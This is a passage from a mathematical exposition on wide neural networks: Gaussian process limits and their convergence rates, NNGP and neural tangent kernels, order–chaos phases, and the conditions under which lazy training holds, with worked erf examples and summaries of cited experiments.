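| 1,000 | 2.8% | 0.0024 |

The kurtosis falls faster because it averages over hidden layers. The kernel is too large in some networks and too small in others, and to first order these errors cancel. The distribution over many random networks is therefore off by order 1/H. But someone who trains only the output layer of one particular network works with that network's own kernel, which is off by order 1/√H.

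Higher cumulants describe the rest of the distribution. Cumulants are combinations of moments, and those beyond second order are zero for a Gaussian. *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* derives a fourth cumulant of order 1/H and a sixth of order 1/H², and conjectures that each further even order brings another factor of 1/H. For one hidden layer, this follows because cumulants of independent terms add. The cumulant of order 2k is H times a single neuron's, which is proportional to 1/H^k, so the total is proportional to 1/H^(k−1).

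### Proved rates of convergence

A proof needs a single measure of the distance between two random functions, and a common choice is the quadratic Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest root-mean-square gap between outputs that can be achieved by pairing each random network with a draw from the Gaussian process.

Williams expected a rate of 1/√H from general central limit results. Celli and Peccati prove the faster rate 1/H for any fixed finite set of inputs if the weights are Gaussian and the limiting kernel matrix is invertible. For erf neurons with biases, it is enough that the inputs are distinct. The rate can't be improved in general, because earlier work gives a lower bound of the same order even for a single input.

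Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, compare the known bounds and add their own, shown in the last row below. All four rows assume Gaussian weights and use the quadratic Wasserstein distance.

| Inputs compared | Activation function | Proved rate |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed finite set, invertible kernel matrix | erf, tanh, logistic, ReLU | 1/H |
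| A fixed finite set, any kernel matrix | erf, tanh, logistic, ReLU | 1/√H |
| All inputs in a ball at once | smooth functions, including erf | 1/H^(1/8) |
| All inputs in a closed, bounded region at once | polynomials | 1/√H |

The bound in the third row, which Wiederhold and colleagues credit to Favaro and colleagues, also controls the derivatives of the network function. It shrinks so slowly that the width has to grow by a factor of 100 million to cut it tenfold.

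The rates for finite sets leave out a constant that depends on the inputs. For polynomial activation functions, Wiederhold and colleagues show that the total error at n inputs is at most a constant times √(n/H), at least on the regular grids for which they verify their conditions. This bound is informative only if the network has more neurons than there are inputs. Dividing the total error by √n gives an error per input, whose bound does not depend on n.

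For erf the same step fails. The bound used for the second row divides by the square root of the smallest positive eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. As inputs get closer together, that eigenvalue can approach zero, which makes the bound useless. But these are upper bounds, so actual networks may be much closer to the limit.

Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, proves a convergence rate of 1/√H for non-Gaussian weights with enough finite moments. For one hidden layer and one input, the theorem requires the first twenty moments to be finite. Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, bound the distance to a Gaussian process at any time during gradient descent, and their bound also shrinks as a power of the width.

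### How many neurons Williams needed

Williams compared how well a finite network and its Gaussian process predicted data generated from the Gaussian process. He used erf neurons and a single input, drawn from a standard normal distribution. For the finite networks he used Neal's program, which samples weights from the Bayesian posterior. The standard deviations were 10 for the input weights, 2 for the hidden biases, 1.189 for the output weights and 1 for the output bias.

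The two methods usually performed alike only once the network had hundreds of hidden units. The number needed varied a lot with the function drawn from the Gaussian process, and sometimes ten were enough. Williams gives only this rough summary, without error figures for each width.

The weight settings suggest why hundreds of neurons may be needed even though the excess kurtosis at a single input is already tiny at H = 100. With these standard deviations, half of all neurons switch sign within 0.2 of the origin. Only about 3% switch between 1 and 2, although about 14% of the inputs fall there. A random network with 100 neurons has about three switches in that interval, and one with ten neurons usually has none. The Gaussian process can still vary in that interval, so a small network matches it only if the function happens to be simple there. Williams expected the required width to depend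 on the weight variances.

### Feeding the kernel into itself

In a deeper network, each neuron in the second hidden layer receives a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs. By Neal's argument, these sums approach a Gaussian process as the first layer widens. The calculation for one neuron then applies again, with the covariance of this process in place of the previous one.

Let every bias have variance σ_b², and let every weight have variance σ_w² divided by the number of inputs to its layer. The pre-activations of the first layer have covariance K₁(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² x·x′/d. Each further layer then follows

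K_{l+1}(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(s) φ(t)],

where s and t are Gaussian with variances K_l(x, x) and K_l(x′, x′) and covariance K_l(x, x′). For erf neurons the average is the arcsine formula, so

K_{l+1}(x, x′) = σ_b² + (2σ_w²/π) arcsin( 2K_l(x, x′) / √((1 + 2K_l(x, x))(1 + 2K_l(x′, x′))) ).

A computer can evaluate the kernel of a fifty-layer network by applying this line once per layer.

Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, tracks the leading finite-width corrections from layer to layer. The infinite-width covariance is exact for a finite network with one hidden layer, but with two or more it is off by order 1/H, because the recursion averages over Gaussian pre-activations and only those of the first layer are exactly Gaussian in a finite network.

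Independence also fails in deeper layers. All second-layer neurons take input from the same first layer, so they share its random empirical kernel, much as the output weights in Williams's example shared a random variance. Unlike that variance, the kernel approaches a fixed limit as the first layer widens, so the dependence fades.

Celli proves convergence for general weights and activation functions when depth and width grow together, but the depth L must stay below the cube root of half the base-2 logarithm of the width H. At a width of one million, this limit is about 2.15 hidden layers, and ten layers would need a width above 2^2000. This condition is much stricter than some networks require. For ReLU networks with Gaussian weights of suitable variance, Celli bounds the error at one input by a term of order √(L/H).

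### Ordered and chaotic phases

Repeating the recursion many times leads to one of two outcomes, depending on σ_w² and σ_b². The variance K_l(x, x) of an erf network settles at a fixed value K*. Now take two inputs whose pre-activations differ slightly. An activation function multiplies a small difference by its slope φ′(s), and the next layer's weights multiply the mean squared difference by σ_w². So each layer multiplies the mean squared difference by

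χ = σ_w² E[φ′(s)²], where s has variance K*.

In *Critical Initialization of Wide and Deep Neural Networks using Partial Jacobians*, Doshi, He and Gromov (2021) obtain the same factor from the derivatives of later layers' pre-activations with respect to those of earlier layers.

If χ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase. The correlation between every pair of inputs approaches 1 with depth, so a deep random network is nearly a constant function. If χ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and even very similar inputs drift apart until their correlation settles at a value below 1. In both phases, the kernel of a very deep network retains almost no information about how similar two distinct inputs were.

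For erf, the slope is φ′(z) = (2/√π) e^(−z²), and the Gaussian average gives

χ = 4σ_w² / (π√(1 + 4K*)).

Setting χ = 1 and requiring that K* reproduce itself under the recursion gives the boundary between the phases:

σ_w² = (π/4) √(1 + 4K*),

σ_b² = K* − ½ √(1 + 4K*) arcsin(2K*/(1 + 2K*)).

| K* | σ_w² on the boundary | σ_b² on the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.785 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.360 | 0.047 |
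| 1 | 1.756 | 0.184 |
| 2 | 2.356 | 0.609 |

Larger weights push the network towards chaos, and larger biases push it towards order. With σ_b² = 0.1, the boundary between order and chaos is at σ_w² ≈ 1.55. At σ_w² = 1, χ is about 0.80, and fifty layers shrink a small squared difference to about a hundred-thousandth of its size. At σ_w² = 2, χ is about 1.12, and fifty layers would magnify a small enough squared difference about 270 times.

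Doshi and colleagues call 1/|log χ| the correlation length. It is the number of layers over which differences change by a factor of e, about 4 layers in the ordered example and 9 in the chaotic one. On the boundary it is infinite, and differences change only as a power of the depth. They measured χ in random networks with 50 layers of 500 neurons and found a boundary close to the one given by the infinite-width formulas. The factor χ also determines how gradients grow or shrink as they pass back through the layers, so the phases matter for training.

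### Bayesian training of the infinite network

A Bayesian prediction averages over random networks, each weighted by how well it fits the labels. For a finite network, this average is an integral over all the network's weights, and estimating it in practice requires long sampling runs.

Williams's derivation removes the weights from the problem. The labels depend on the weights only through the network's outputs at the training inputs, so prediction requires only the joint prior distribution of those outputs and the output f(x) at the new input x. In the infinite network this distribution is Gaussian with covariance K. If each label is an output plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², the labels and f(x) are jointly Gaussian too.

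The rest is a standard property of Gaussian variables. Take the weighted sum of labels from kernel regression, with σ² added to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix K:

f̂(x) = k(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹ y.

With these coefficients, the remainder f(x) − f̂(x) is uncorrelated with every label. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, so observing the labels doesn't change the remainder's variance or its mean, which is zero. The Bayesian prediction is therefore f̂(x), and the remainder's variance measures its uncertainty. This method is called Gaussian process regression. Williams remarks on the paradox that an infinite network can be easier to compute with than a finite one.

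Only the last step of the argument uses the Gaussian distribution. The coefficients depend only on the covariance, which the kernel gives exactly at every width for one hidden layer. So even for random networks with ten neurons, f̂ has the smallest mean squared error of any prediction that is linear in the labels. But in a finite network, the prediction error can be uncorrelated with the labels without being independent of them, so a nonlinear function of the labels can predict better.

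For a fixed set of training examples, this advantage fades as the network widens. Celli and Peccati prove that the finite network's posterior approaches the Gaussian process posterior at rate 1/H. The advantage can be large when there are many examples relative to the number of weights. In *Computing with Finite and Infinite Networks*, Winther analyses labels generated by a finite erf network and finds that a Bayesian network of the same size learns no faster than the Gaussian process until there are about 2.5 examples per input weight. Beyond that point, the network's error drops well below the Gaussian process's.

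## Which kernel governs gradient descent

If gradient descent trains only the output weights, the kernel that describes it is the arcsine kernel. If it trains the input weights too, the kernel gains a second term and the predictions change.

### From weights to outputs

Let θ be the list of all trainable parameters, and let ∇f(x) be the list of derivatives of the output f(x) with respect to them. When the learning rate η is very small, the steps of gradient descent merge into a continuous motion called gradient flow. For the squared loss it is

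dθ/dt = −η Σ_i (f(x_i) − y_i) ∇f(x_i).

The output at an input x changes only because the parameters change. By the chain rule, its rate of change is ∇f(x)·dθ/dt, so

df(x)/dt = −η Σ_i Θ(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

Θ is the tangent kernel. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced it in 2018, in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (the 2022 survey has the same main title). For all the training inputs together, the equation reads

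df/dt = −ηΘ(f − y),

where f and y are the lists of outputs and labels and Θ is the n × n kernel matrix.

This equation is exact at every width. An error on training example x_i changes the output at x in proportion to Θ(x, x_i). But the derivatives in Θ depend on the current parameters, so in general Θ changes during training and the equation has no simple solution.

If Θ stays constant, the equation is linear and its solution is

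f_t(X) = y + e^(−ηΘt) (f_0(X) − y).

At any other input x, the output is

f_t(x) = f_0(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηΘt)) (y − f_0(X)).

If Θ is invertible, the exponential goes to zero and training ends at

f_∞(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ y + [f_0(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ f_0(X)].

The first term is kernel regression with the tangent kernel. The bracketed term is what remains of the random starting function after training. It is zero at the training inputs, and its average over random initializations is zero everywhere, so kernel regression gives the mean prediction of many trained networks.

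After k finite steps of gradient descent, (I − ηΘ)^k replaces the exponential. It shrinks to zero as k grows only if the learning rate η is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of Θ. For other losses, the derivative of the loss with respect to f replaces f − y. With cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the equation has no closed-form solution even for a constant kernel, and Lee and colleagues solve it numerically.

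### A second term from the input weights

Write the network with one hidden layer as

f(x) = (1/√H) Σ_j v_j φ(u_j·x),

where all the weights start as independent Gaussians of variance 1 and there is no output bias. The derivative with respect to v_j is φ(u_j·x)/√H. The derivative with respect to u_j is v_j φ′(u_j·x) x/√H. Multiplying the derivatives at two inputs and adding them up gives the empirical tangent kernel

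(1/H) Σ_j φ(u_j·x) φ(u_j·x′) + (x·x′) (1/H) Σ_j v_j² φ′(u_j·x) φ′(u_j·x′).

The output weights contribute the first sum and the input weights contribute the second. Both are averages over independent neurons, so they approach their expected values as H grows. Since v_j² has mean 1 and is independent of u_j, the limit is

Θ(x, x′) = V(x, x′) + (x·x′) V̇(x, x′), where V̇(x, x′) = E[φ′(s) φ′(t)]

and s and t are again one neuron's pre-activations at x and x′. Training only the output layer removes the second term and leaves V, which is the arcsine kernel for erf neurons.

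The second term also has a closed form for erf. The product of the two slopes is (4/π) e^(−s²−t²), and a standard Gaussian integral gives

V̇(x, x′) = (4/π) det(I + 2K)^(−1/2) = 4 / (π √((1 + 2a)(1 + 2b) − 4c²)).

Here K is the 2 × 2 covariance matrix of s and t, with a and b on the diagonal and c off the diagonal. Differentiating the arcsine formula with respect to c gives the same expression, which is a check on both formulas.

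In the earlier example, the inputs x and x′ have length 1 and are 45° apart, and the network has no biases. For x with itself, the determinant is 9 − 4 = 5 and V̇ is 0.569. For the pair, the determinant is 9 − 2 = 7 and V̇ is 0.481, and multiplying by x·x′ = 0.707 gives 0.340. If the network is trained on x alone, with label 1, the mean prediction at x′ is the kernel's value for the pair divided by its value for x with itself.

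| Trained weights | Kernel at (x, x) | Kernel at (x, x′) | Mean prediction at x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 0.465 | 0.313 | 0.673 |
| Input weights only | 0.569 | 0.340 | 0.598 |
| All layers | 1.034 | 0.653 | 0.631 |

Training all layers transfers less of the label at x to the prediction at x′, because the input-weight term falls off faster as the angle between x and x′ grows. It also fits the label faster, halving the error at x by ηt = 0.67, compared with 1.49 when only the output layer is trained.

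### Steep activation functions

The gap between 0.673 and 0.631 is small, but it grows when the neurons switch more sharply. Replacing erf(z) with erf(mz), where m sets the steepness, multiplies a, b and c by m² in both formulas and puts an extra factor of m² in front of V̇.

| Steepness m | Θ(x, x) | Θ(x, x′) | Prediction, output layer trained | Prediction, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
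| 1 | 1.034 | 0.653 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| 2 | 1.932 | 0.947 | 0.621 | 0.490 |
| 5 | 4.041 | 1.100 | 0.558 | 0.272 |
| 20 | 13.697 | 1.134 | 0.516 | 0.083 |

As m grows, the arcsine kernel approaches the threshold kernel and the prediction in the fourth column approaches 0.5. The tangent kernel has no such limit, because Θ(x, x) grows in proportion to m while the kernel's value for distinct inputs stays finite. *A generalized neural tangent kernel for surrogate gradient learning* (Eilers, Memmesheimer and Goedeke, 2024) analyses this case for networks of any depth. In the limit, the mean prediction equals the label at each training input and zero everywhere else, which is useless for regression, but the sign of the prediction at large finite m can still separate two classes.

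With a large weight variance, the arcsine kernel therefore gives a usable predictor, but the corresponding network barely generalizes in the infinite-width limit when all its layers are trained.

### The position of the factor 1/√H

Moving the factor 1/√H from in front of the sum into the variance of the output weights made no difference for random networks, but it does under gradient descent. Without the factor in front, the derivative with respect to v_j is φ(u_j·x), so the output weights contribute about H·V to the tangent kernel, while the input weights still contribute (x·x′)V̇. In the example, the output weights account for 99.9% of Θ(x, x) at H = 1,000.

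The learning rate must then shrink as 1/H to keep training stable, and the contribution of the input weights disappears in the limit. An infinitely wide network of this kind therefore follows the arcsine kernel even though all its weights are trainable. Lee and colleagues show that the two versions train identically if each layer has a suitable learning rate. Which kernel applies therefore depends on the layers' learning rates as well as on which weights are trainable. The rest of this section keeps the factor in front and uses one learning rate for all layers.

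### Deeper networks

For several hidden layers, the tangent kernel follows a recursion alongside the one for K_l, the covariance of the pre-activations in layer l. It starts from Θ₁ = K₁, and each further layer gives

Θ_{l+1}(x, x′) = K_{l+1}(x, x′) + σ_w² Θ_l(x, x′) V̇_l(x, x′),

where V̇_l is the average product of slopes for pre-activations with covariance K_l. As Jacot and colleagues explain, K_{l+1} represents learning in the last layer and the other term represents learning in all the layers below it. For erf neurons, both terms have closed forms, so a computer can evaluate the kernel of a deep network as easily as the NNGP kernel.

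When x = x′ and the variance has settled at K*, σ_w²V̇_l is the factor χ that distinguishes the ordered phase from the chaotic phase. Each layer then multiplies Θ(x, x) by χ and adds K*. In the ordered phase, Θ(x, x) levels off at K*/(1 − χ). It grows in proportion to depth on the boundary and exponentially with depth in the chaotic phase. In both cases, the largest stable learning rate shrinks as layers are added.

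### The linearization theorem

Jacot and colleagues proved that the tangent kernel Θ stays constant during training in the infinite-width limit. For a random network, Θ approaches a fixed limit if the activation function has a bounded slope. It stays at that limit up to any fixed training time if the activation's second derivative is also bounded and the total error accumulated over that time stays bounded. The squared loss satisfies the condition on total error because the error never increases during training. The proof takes the hidden layers to infinite width one after another, but this order is irrelevant for a network with one hidden layer.

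Lee and colleagues let all the layers widen together and bound the error at finite width. They compare the network with its linear approximation at initialization,

f_lin(x) = f_0(x) + ∇f_0(x)·(θ − θ_0),

which is linear in the parameters but still a nonlinear function of x. Because its derivatives don't change, its tangent kernel is exactly constant. The theorem covers the squared loss and assumes the following:

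- The hidden layers have equal widths, or widths in fixed proportion.
- The training inputs are distinct and lie in a bounded region.
- The limiting kernel matrix Θ has a smallest eigenvalue λ_min above zero.
- The activation function has a bounded slope, and the slope itself changes at a bounded rate.
- The learning rate is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue.

Then, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the outputs of the network and its linear approximation differ by at most a constant times 1/√H at any input of length up to 1. This bound holds throughout training, however long it lasts. The tangent kernel on the training inputs also changes by at most order 1/√H.

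Erf, tanh and the logistic function meet the condition on the slope. For erf, the slope never exceeds 1.13 and changes at a rate of at most 0.97. ReLU does not meet the condition because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Many of the experiments that support the theorem use ReLU anyway, and Jacot and colleagues suspect that their smoothness assumptions are not strictly necessary.

The eigenvalue condition can fail for an erf network without biases. Its tangent kernel is odd, like the arcsine kernel, so a training set that contains both x and −x makes the matrix singular. Jacot and colleagues prove that the eigenvalue is positive for networks with biases and inputs of length 1, given any non-polynomial activation function with bounded slope.

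The proof first shows that while the smallest eigenvalue of the current kernel stays above λ_min/3, the training error shrinks exponentially, which limits the total distance the parameters can travel. Within that distance, the derivatives of a wide network change very little, and so does the kernel. Its smallest eigenvalue therefore never falls to λ_min/3, and the error keeps shrinking exponentially. A standard inequality for differential equations then shows that this small change in the kernel causes only a small difference in the outputs.

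The argument works once the width exceeds a constant divided by λ_min⁴, among other conditions. If some training inputs lie close together and λ_min is ten times smaller, this sufficient width is 10,000 times larger. This bound is a poor guide to the width a given problem needs, but it shows why the 1/√H rate alone does not guarantee a small error. The same method applies to other architectures. For example, Tirer and colleagues use it for residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input.

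### Small movements with a large combined effect

In this limit, each weight's movement shrinks to zero, but the network still learns the labels. In the one-example problem, suppose the output at x starts at 0 and the label is 1. Under the linear approximation, gradient flow ends when the parameters have moved by ∇f(x)/Θ(x, x). The squared length of this movement is 1/Θ(x, x) = 0.967 at any width.

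With two-dimensional inputs and no biases, the movement is spread across 3H weights. The typical change per weight is 0.057 at H = 100 and 0.0057 at H = 10,000, while the typical weight has size 1. Each change alters f(x) by an amount of order 1/H. Gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that raises f(x), so about 3H of these effects add up to a change of 1. If the weights moved by the same amounts in random directions, most of the effects would cancel and the total would be of order 1/√H.

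Each hidden neuron's output also shifts by only about 1/√H, so the features hardly change. But these small shifts together supply the term (x·x′)V̇, which accounts for 55% of the change in f(x) in the example.

### A Gaussian ensemble that is not a posterior

In the infinite-width limit, the outputs of an ensemble of networks trained on the same data from different random starts follow a joint Gaussian distribution at every moment of training. This is because f_t(x) is a constant plus a weighted sum of the initial outputs f_0(x) and f_0(X), which are jointly Gaussian.

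The formula for f_∞ also shows why training only the output layer gives the Bayesian posterior. With output-layer training, the bracketed term is f_0(x) − V(x, X)V⁻¹f_0(X), where V without arguments is the kernel matrix on the training inputs. This is the error left when Gaussian process regression predicts f_0(x) from f_0(X), so its variance is the posterior variance. The result requires the covariance kernel of the initial outputs to be the same as the kernel that governs training.

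Training all layers breaks this match. The initial outputs still have covariance V, but the regression weights now come from Θ. The remainder stays correlated with the initial outputs at the training inputs, and its variance can't be smaller than the posterior variance, because the weights from V are the ones that minimize it. In the one-example problem, the three candidate distributions at x′ are:

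| Distribution | Mean at x′ | Variance at x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer trained (posterior for prior covariance V) | 0.673 | 0.254 |
| All layers trained | 0.631 | 0.255 |
| Posterior for prior covariance Θ | 0.631 | 0.622 |

The fully trained ensemble has the mean of one posterior and almost the variance of the other. No single prior accounts for the ensemble both before and after training. A posterior with no data is the prior, so the prior must match the untrained networks, whose covariance is V. Conditioning that prior on the label gives a mean of 0.673, while the trained ensemble's mean is 0.631. A different prior could reproduce the trained mean and variance for this one training set, but it would not match the untrained networks.

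This matters to anyone who uses the spread of an ensemble as an error bar. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) restores a Bayesian interpretation by adding an untrained random function to each network. In the example, adding a function with covariance (x·x′)V̇ raises the covariance of the initial outputs from V to Θ. Training then gives the last row of the table, which has the same mean and a much larger variance. The paper proves that, in the infinite-width limit, such ensembles give more cautious predictions than ordinary ones, and reports that finite ensembles closely follow the exact posterior where it is available.

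### Tests on finite networks

Lee and colleagues tested the predicted Gaussian distribution on tanh networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons each. They trained 100 networks from different random starts on the same 128 examples, using all the examples in every step. The weight variance σ_w² was 1.5, the learning rate was 0.5, and the networks had no biases. They then examined the outputs along a straight line between two training inputs from different classes.

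Throughout training, the mean and variance of the 100 outputs closely followed the formulas for the tangent kernel. The NNGP kernel, which describes training of the last layer alone, gave a similar but noticeably different distribution at the end. The experiment therefore favours the tangent kernel when all layers learn. However, the conditions suit the theory very well, because such a network has about 134 million weights between its hidden layers, or roughly a million per training example.

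Jacot and colleagues trained much narrower ReLU networks, of widths 50 and 1,000, on a very small problem of four points on a circle, with ten random starts at each width. At both widths, the mean and spread of the trained functions were close to the infinite-width prediction. Lee and colleagues found that the error of the linear approximation fell with width and rose as the number of training examples increased from 32 to 4,096.

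The empirical tangent kernel at initialization predicts an individual network's training better than the infinite-width formula does. Lee and colleagues explain that random initialization makes the initial kernel differ from its limit by order 1/√H. In their measurements, the kernel's change during training was closer to order 1/H, which is smaller than the bound in their theorem. Most of the infinite-width formula's error for a wide network therefore comes from the random initialization.

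The steepness of the activation function also affects how wide a network must be for the infinite-width kernel to be accurate. Eilers and colleagues trained erf(mz) networks with two hidden layers on 15 points on a circle, at widths from 10 to 1,000. The empirical tangent kernels approached the infinite-width formula as the width grew, both before and after 10,000 training steps, but more slowly at m = 20 than at m = 2. A steep neuron has a large slope only for pre-activations near zero, so few neurons contribute to the second sum in the kernel and their average fluctuates more.

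Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, compared networks of widths 64, 128, 256 and 512 directly with gradient descent on the infinite-width kernel. The inputs were random points on the unit sphere in five dimensions, and the target was

y = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂x₃ + 0.04x₄² − 0.04.

Their setup differs from Lee's in two ways. The output weights stay fixed, so for one hidden layer only the term (x·x′)V̇ remains, up to a constant factor. The last hidden layer also consists of pairs of identical neurons with opposite output weights, which makes the initial output exactly zero. This removes the bracket from the formula for f_∞, so a single network should follow the kernel prediction without averaging over random starts. In deeper networks, the pairing also cancels the initial derivatives with respect to the weights in all earlier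 layers, so only the last hidden layer's weights contribute to the kernel.

Over five runs, wider networks stayed closer to the kernel's predictions, and their weights moved less from their initial values. Their test errors were also closer to the kernel's. The gap between network and kernel rose briefly at the start of training, then shrank.

That last result is better than the accompanying theorem suggests. For bounded activation functions with bounded first and second derivatives, Zhou and colleagues bound the mean squared gap after T steps by a constant times d(ηT)⁴/H, apart from logarithmic factors. Unlike the bound by Lee and colleagues, this one does not involve λ_min, but it grows with training time, so doubling the training time requires sixteen times the width to keep the same guarantee. If the target function belongs to the kernel's function space and nothing is known about how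 fast the kernel's eigenvalues fall, the width must grow as n^2.5 to guarantee that the error falls at the best possible rate as the number of examples n increases. Ten times as many examples would then require about 316 times as many neurons per layer.

The experiment shows that these requirements can be much stricter than necessary, at least for an easy target. This target is easy because the linear term 0.5x₁ accounts for about 95% of its variance on the sphere, so a network can learn most of the function without changing its features.

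## When the tangent kernel stays fixed during training

The linearization theorem shows that the tangent kernel stays nearly constant when a wide enough network is trained with small steps on the squared loss. It doesn't establish whether the kernel of a particular finite network will stay nearly constant. That depends on the network's width, depth, output scale and initial weights, and on the training data, learning rate and loss.

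### Lazy training and its criterion

Any smooth model follows its linear approximation at the start of training. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training lazy when the model stays close to this approximation until training stops. They argue that the scale of the model's output causes lazy training, and that width matters only through this scale.

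Their argument compares two effects of one small step of gradient descent on the squared loss. Let f₀ be the list of initial outputs on the training inputs, and let ∇f₀ and ∇²f₀ be their first and second derivatives with respect to the parameters. The step lowers the loss by a fraction of about 2η‖∇f₀‖². It changes the first derivatives by a fraction of at most η‖f₀ − y‖‖∇²f₀‖. Training is lazy if the loss falls much faster than the derivatives change, and this is so when

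κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ ‖∇²f₀‖ / ‖∇f₀‖²

is much smaller than 1. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. After K steps of suitable size, the outputs of the model and its linear approximation differ by at most about K²κ times the initial error.

Now multiply the output by a constant α. Both derivatives grow by a factor of α, so

κ = (1/α) ‖αf₀ − y‖ ‖∇²f₀‖ / ‖∇f₀‖².

If the initial output is zero, κ falls as 1/α. When α is larger, the parameters move less before the output reaches the labels, so the derivatives change less.

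This argument does not require a neural network. For example, the model α(w² − 1) has a single parameter w and outputs zero at the starting point w = 1. To fit the label 1, w² must reach 1 + 1/α. The tangent kernel is 4α²w², so training increases it by a fraction of exactly 1/α. The kernel doubles at α = 1 and grows by 1% at α = 100.

For a network with one hidden layer, write the factor in front of the sum over neurons as p. The squared length of the gradient adds up over neurons, so it is of order p²H. The second derivatives don't mix the parameters of different neurons, so their norm is that of the single most curved neuron, which is of order p apart from a logarithmic factor. The initial output is a sum of H random terms and is of order p√H. Together these give a κ of order

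1/√H + 1/(pH),

which is the bound that Chizat and colleagues prove. Under the standard scaling, p is 1/√H and both terms shrink as the network widens. Under the mean-field scaling, p is 1/H and the second term stays of order 1, so the network does not become lazy however wide it is.

In a ReLU network, larger initial weights have the same effect as a larger α. Chizat and colleagues show this with a small ReLU network trained on labels from a network of three neurons. When the initial weights were small, the neurons turned towards the directions of those three neurons, but when they were large, the network fitted the data with little change in its weights. Larger initial weights do not have the same effect in sigmoidal networks, because large input weights saturate the neurons instead of scaling up their outputs.

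### The crossover in output scale

In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) measured where lazy training ends. They multiplied the output of a standard-scaled network by α and subtracted the initial output, varying α over 11 orders of magnitude. Without the subtraction, training did not converge for large α. Most of the networks had three hidden layers, and the main task was to sort 10,000 images of clothing into two groups.

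The relative change in the tangent kernel depended on α and the width H only through the product α√H. Curves for different widths coincided when plotted against this product, as did the test errors after rescaling. The crossover therefore lies at α of order 1/√H, which is the mean-field scaling. When α√H was large, the kernel's relative change was proportional to 1/(α√H).

The product α√H determines whether the kernel stays fixed because it sets how fast the pre-activations move. At initialization, changing one neuron's pre-activation by 1 changes the output by about 1/√H. If the training speed is normalized so that a lazy network fits the data in a time of order 1, each pre-activation moves at a rate of about 1/(α√H). When α√H is large, training ends before the pre-activations have moved much, so the kernel stays nearly fixed. When α√H is small, the pre-activations change by order 1 after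 a time of about α√H, while the loss is still high, and the kernel changes with them.

The change from one regime to the other is gradual, unlike the sharp transition at which a network first has enough parameters to fit its data (Geiger, Petrini and Wyart, 2020, *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*). In the clothing experiment, the test error matched that of the frozen initial kernel only once α√H reached about 1,000. At α = 1, that corresponds to a million neurons per layer, so a network can be well into the lazy regime and still differ measurably from its initial kernel.

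These networks used ReLU or Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, rather than a sigmoidal activation. The argument for the crossover assumes only that the activation has a bounded slope, so it should also apply to tanh and erf. Smoothness may even help, because the ReLU networks had an additional intermediate regime in which the kernel changed only as 1/√α, probably because of the kink at zero. The behaviour far into the feature-learning regime is less likely to carry over. There the kernel grew roughly as a power of 1/(α√H), with an exponent of 1.25 for two hidden layers and 1.7 for five. Geiger and colleagues derive similar exponents by assuming that the neurons' outputs keep growing with their pre-activations, whereas a sigmoidal neuron's output levels off.

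### Depth and initial weights

The best direct evidence on sigmoidal networks concerns depth. In *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks*, Seleznova and Kutyniok tested tanh and ReLU networks of widths 50, 100, 200 and 500, with a bias variance of 1. For each setting they drew 200 random initializations and divided the average of Θ(x, x)² by the square of the average of Θ(x, x). This ratio is 1 plus the relative variance of the kernel, so a value near 1 means the kernel is nearly deterministic. The misprint in the paper's recurrence for erf does not affect these measurements, because Seleznova and Kutyniok made them using automatic differentiation of actual networks.

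In the ordered phase, the ratio stayed close to 1 at every depth. In the chaotic phase, it grew with depth until the kernel's standard deviation exceeded its mean. On the boundary, the standard deviation was a fraction of the mean even in very deep networks. Shallow networks had a nearly deterministic kernel in both phases. Tanh and ReLU networks behaved alike, except that the boundary for tanh lies at a larger weight variance.

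For ReLU networks in the chaotic phase, the ratio grew exponentially with depth divided by width, and the curves for different widths coincided when plotted against this quantity. By this rule, a network with 100 layers of 500 neurons has about as variable a kernel as one with 10 layers of 50. The published figures do not include this plot for tanh.

A rough explanation is that each layer multiplies the squared length of the gradients passing back through it by a random factor with a relative variance of about c/H, for some constant c. After L layers, the ratio is about (1 + c/H)^L, or e^(cL/H). In the chaotic phase, the earliest layers have the largest gradients, and these have been multiplied by nearly all the random factors. In the ordered phase, the last few layers contribute most of the kernel, so adding layers has little effect.

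The second experiment tracked the kernel during training. The networks had 256 neurons per layer and were trained on 128 MNIST images of handwritten digits with the squared loss, at a learning rate of 0.00001 and for at most 100,000 steps. In the chaotic phase, the kernel matrix changed substantially, and more so in deeper networks. In the ordered phase, it changed little at any depth. Near the boundary, the change was larger than in the ordered phase but still much smaller than the kernel itself.

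Seleznova and Kutyniok conclude that deep networks in the ordered phase follow the theory. Their training results support this less than they appear to, because most ordered networks with 20 layers did not reach a low training loss. The criterion for lazy training compares the change in the derivatives with the fall in the loss, so a fixed kernel is weak evidence of lazy training when the loss has hardly fallen. Inputs become nearly indistinguishable deep in the ordered phase, and fitting their labels could require the parameters to move far. The experiment doesn't show whether the kernel would stay fixed if they did.

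### The number of training examples

The distance the parameters must move depends on the data. If the initial output is zero, fitting the labels under the linear approximation moves the parameters a squared distance of yᵀΘ⁻¹y. Each additional example adds a constraint, so it can never shorten this distance. It increases the distance most when its input is close to an earlier one but its label is different.

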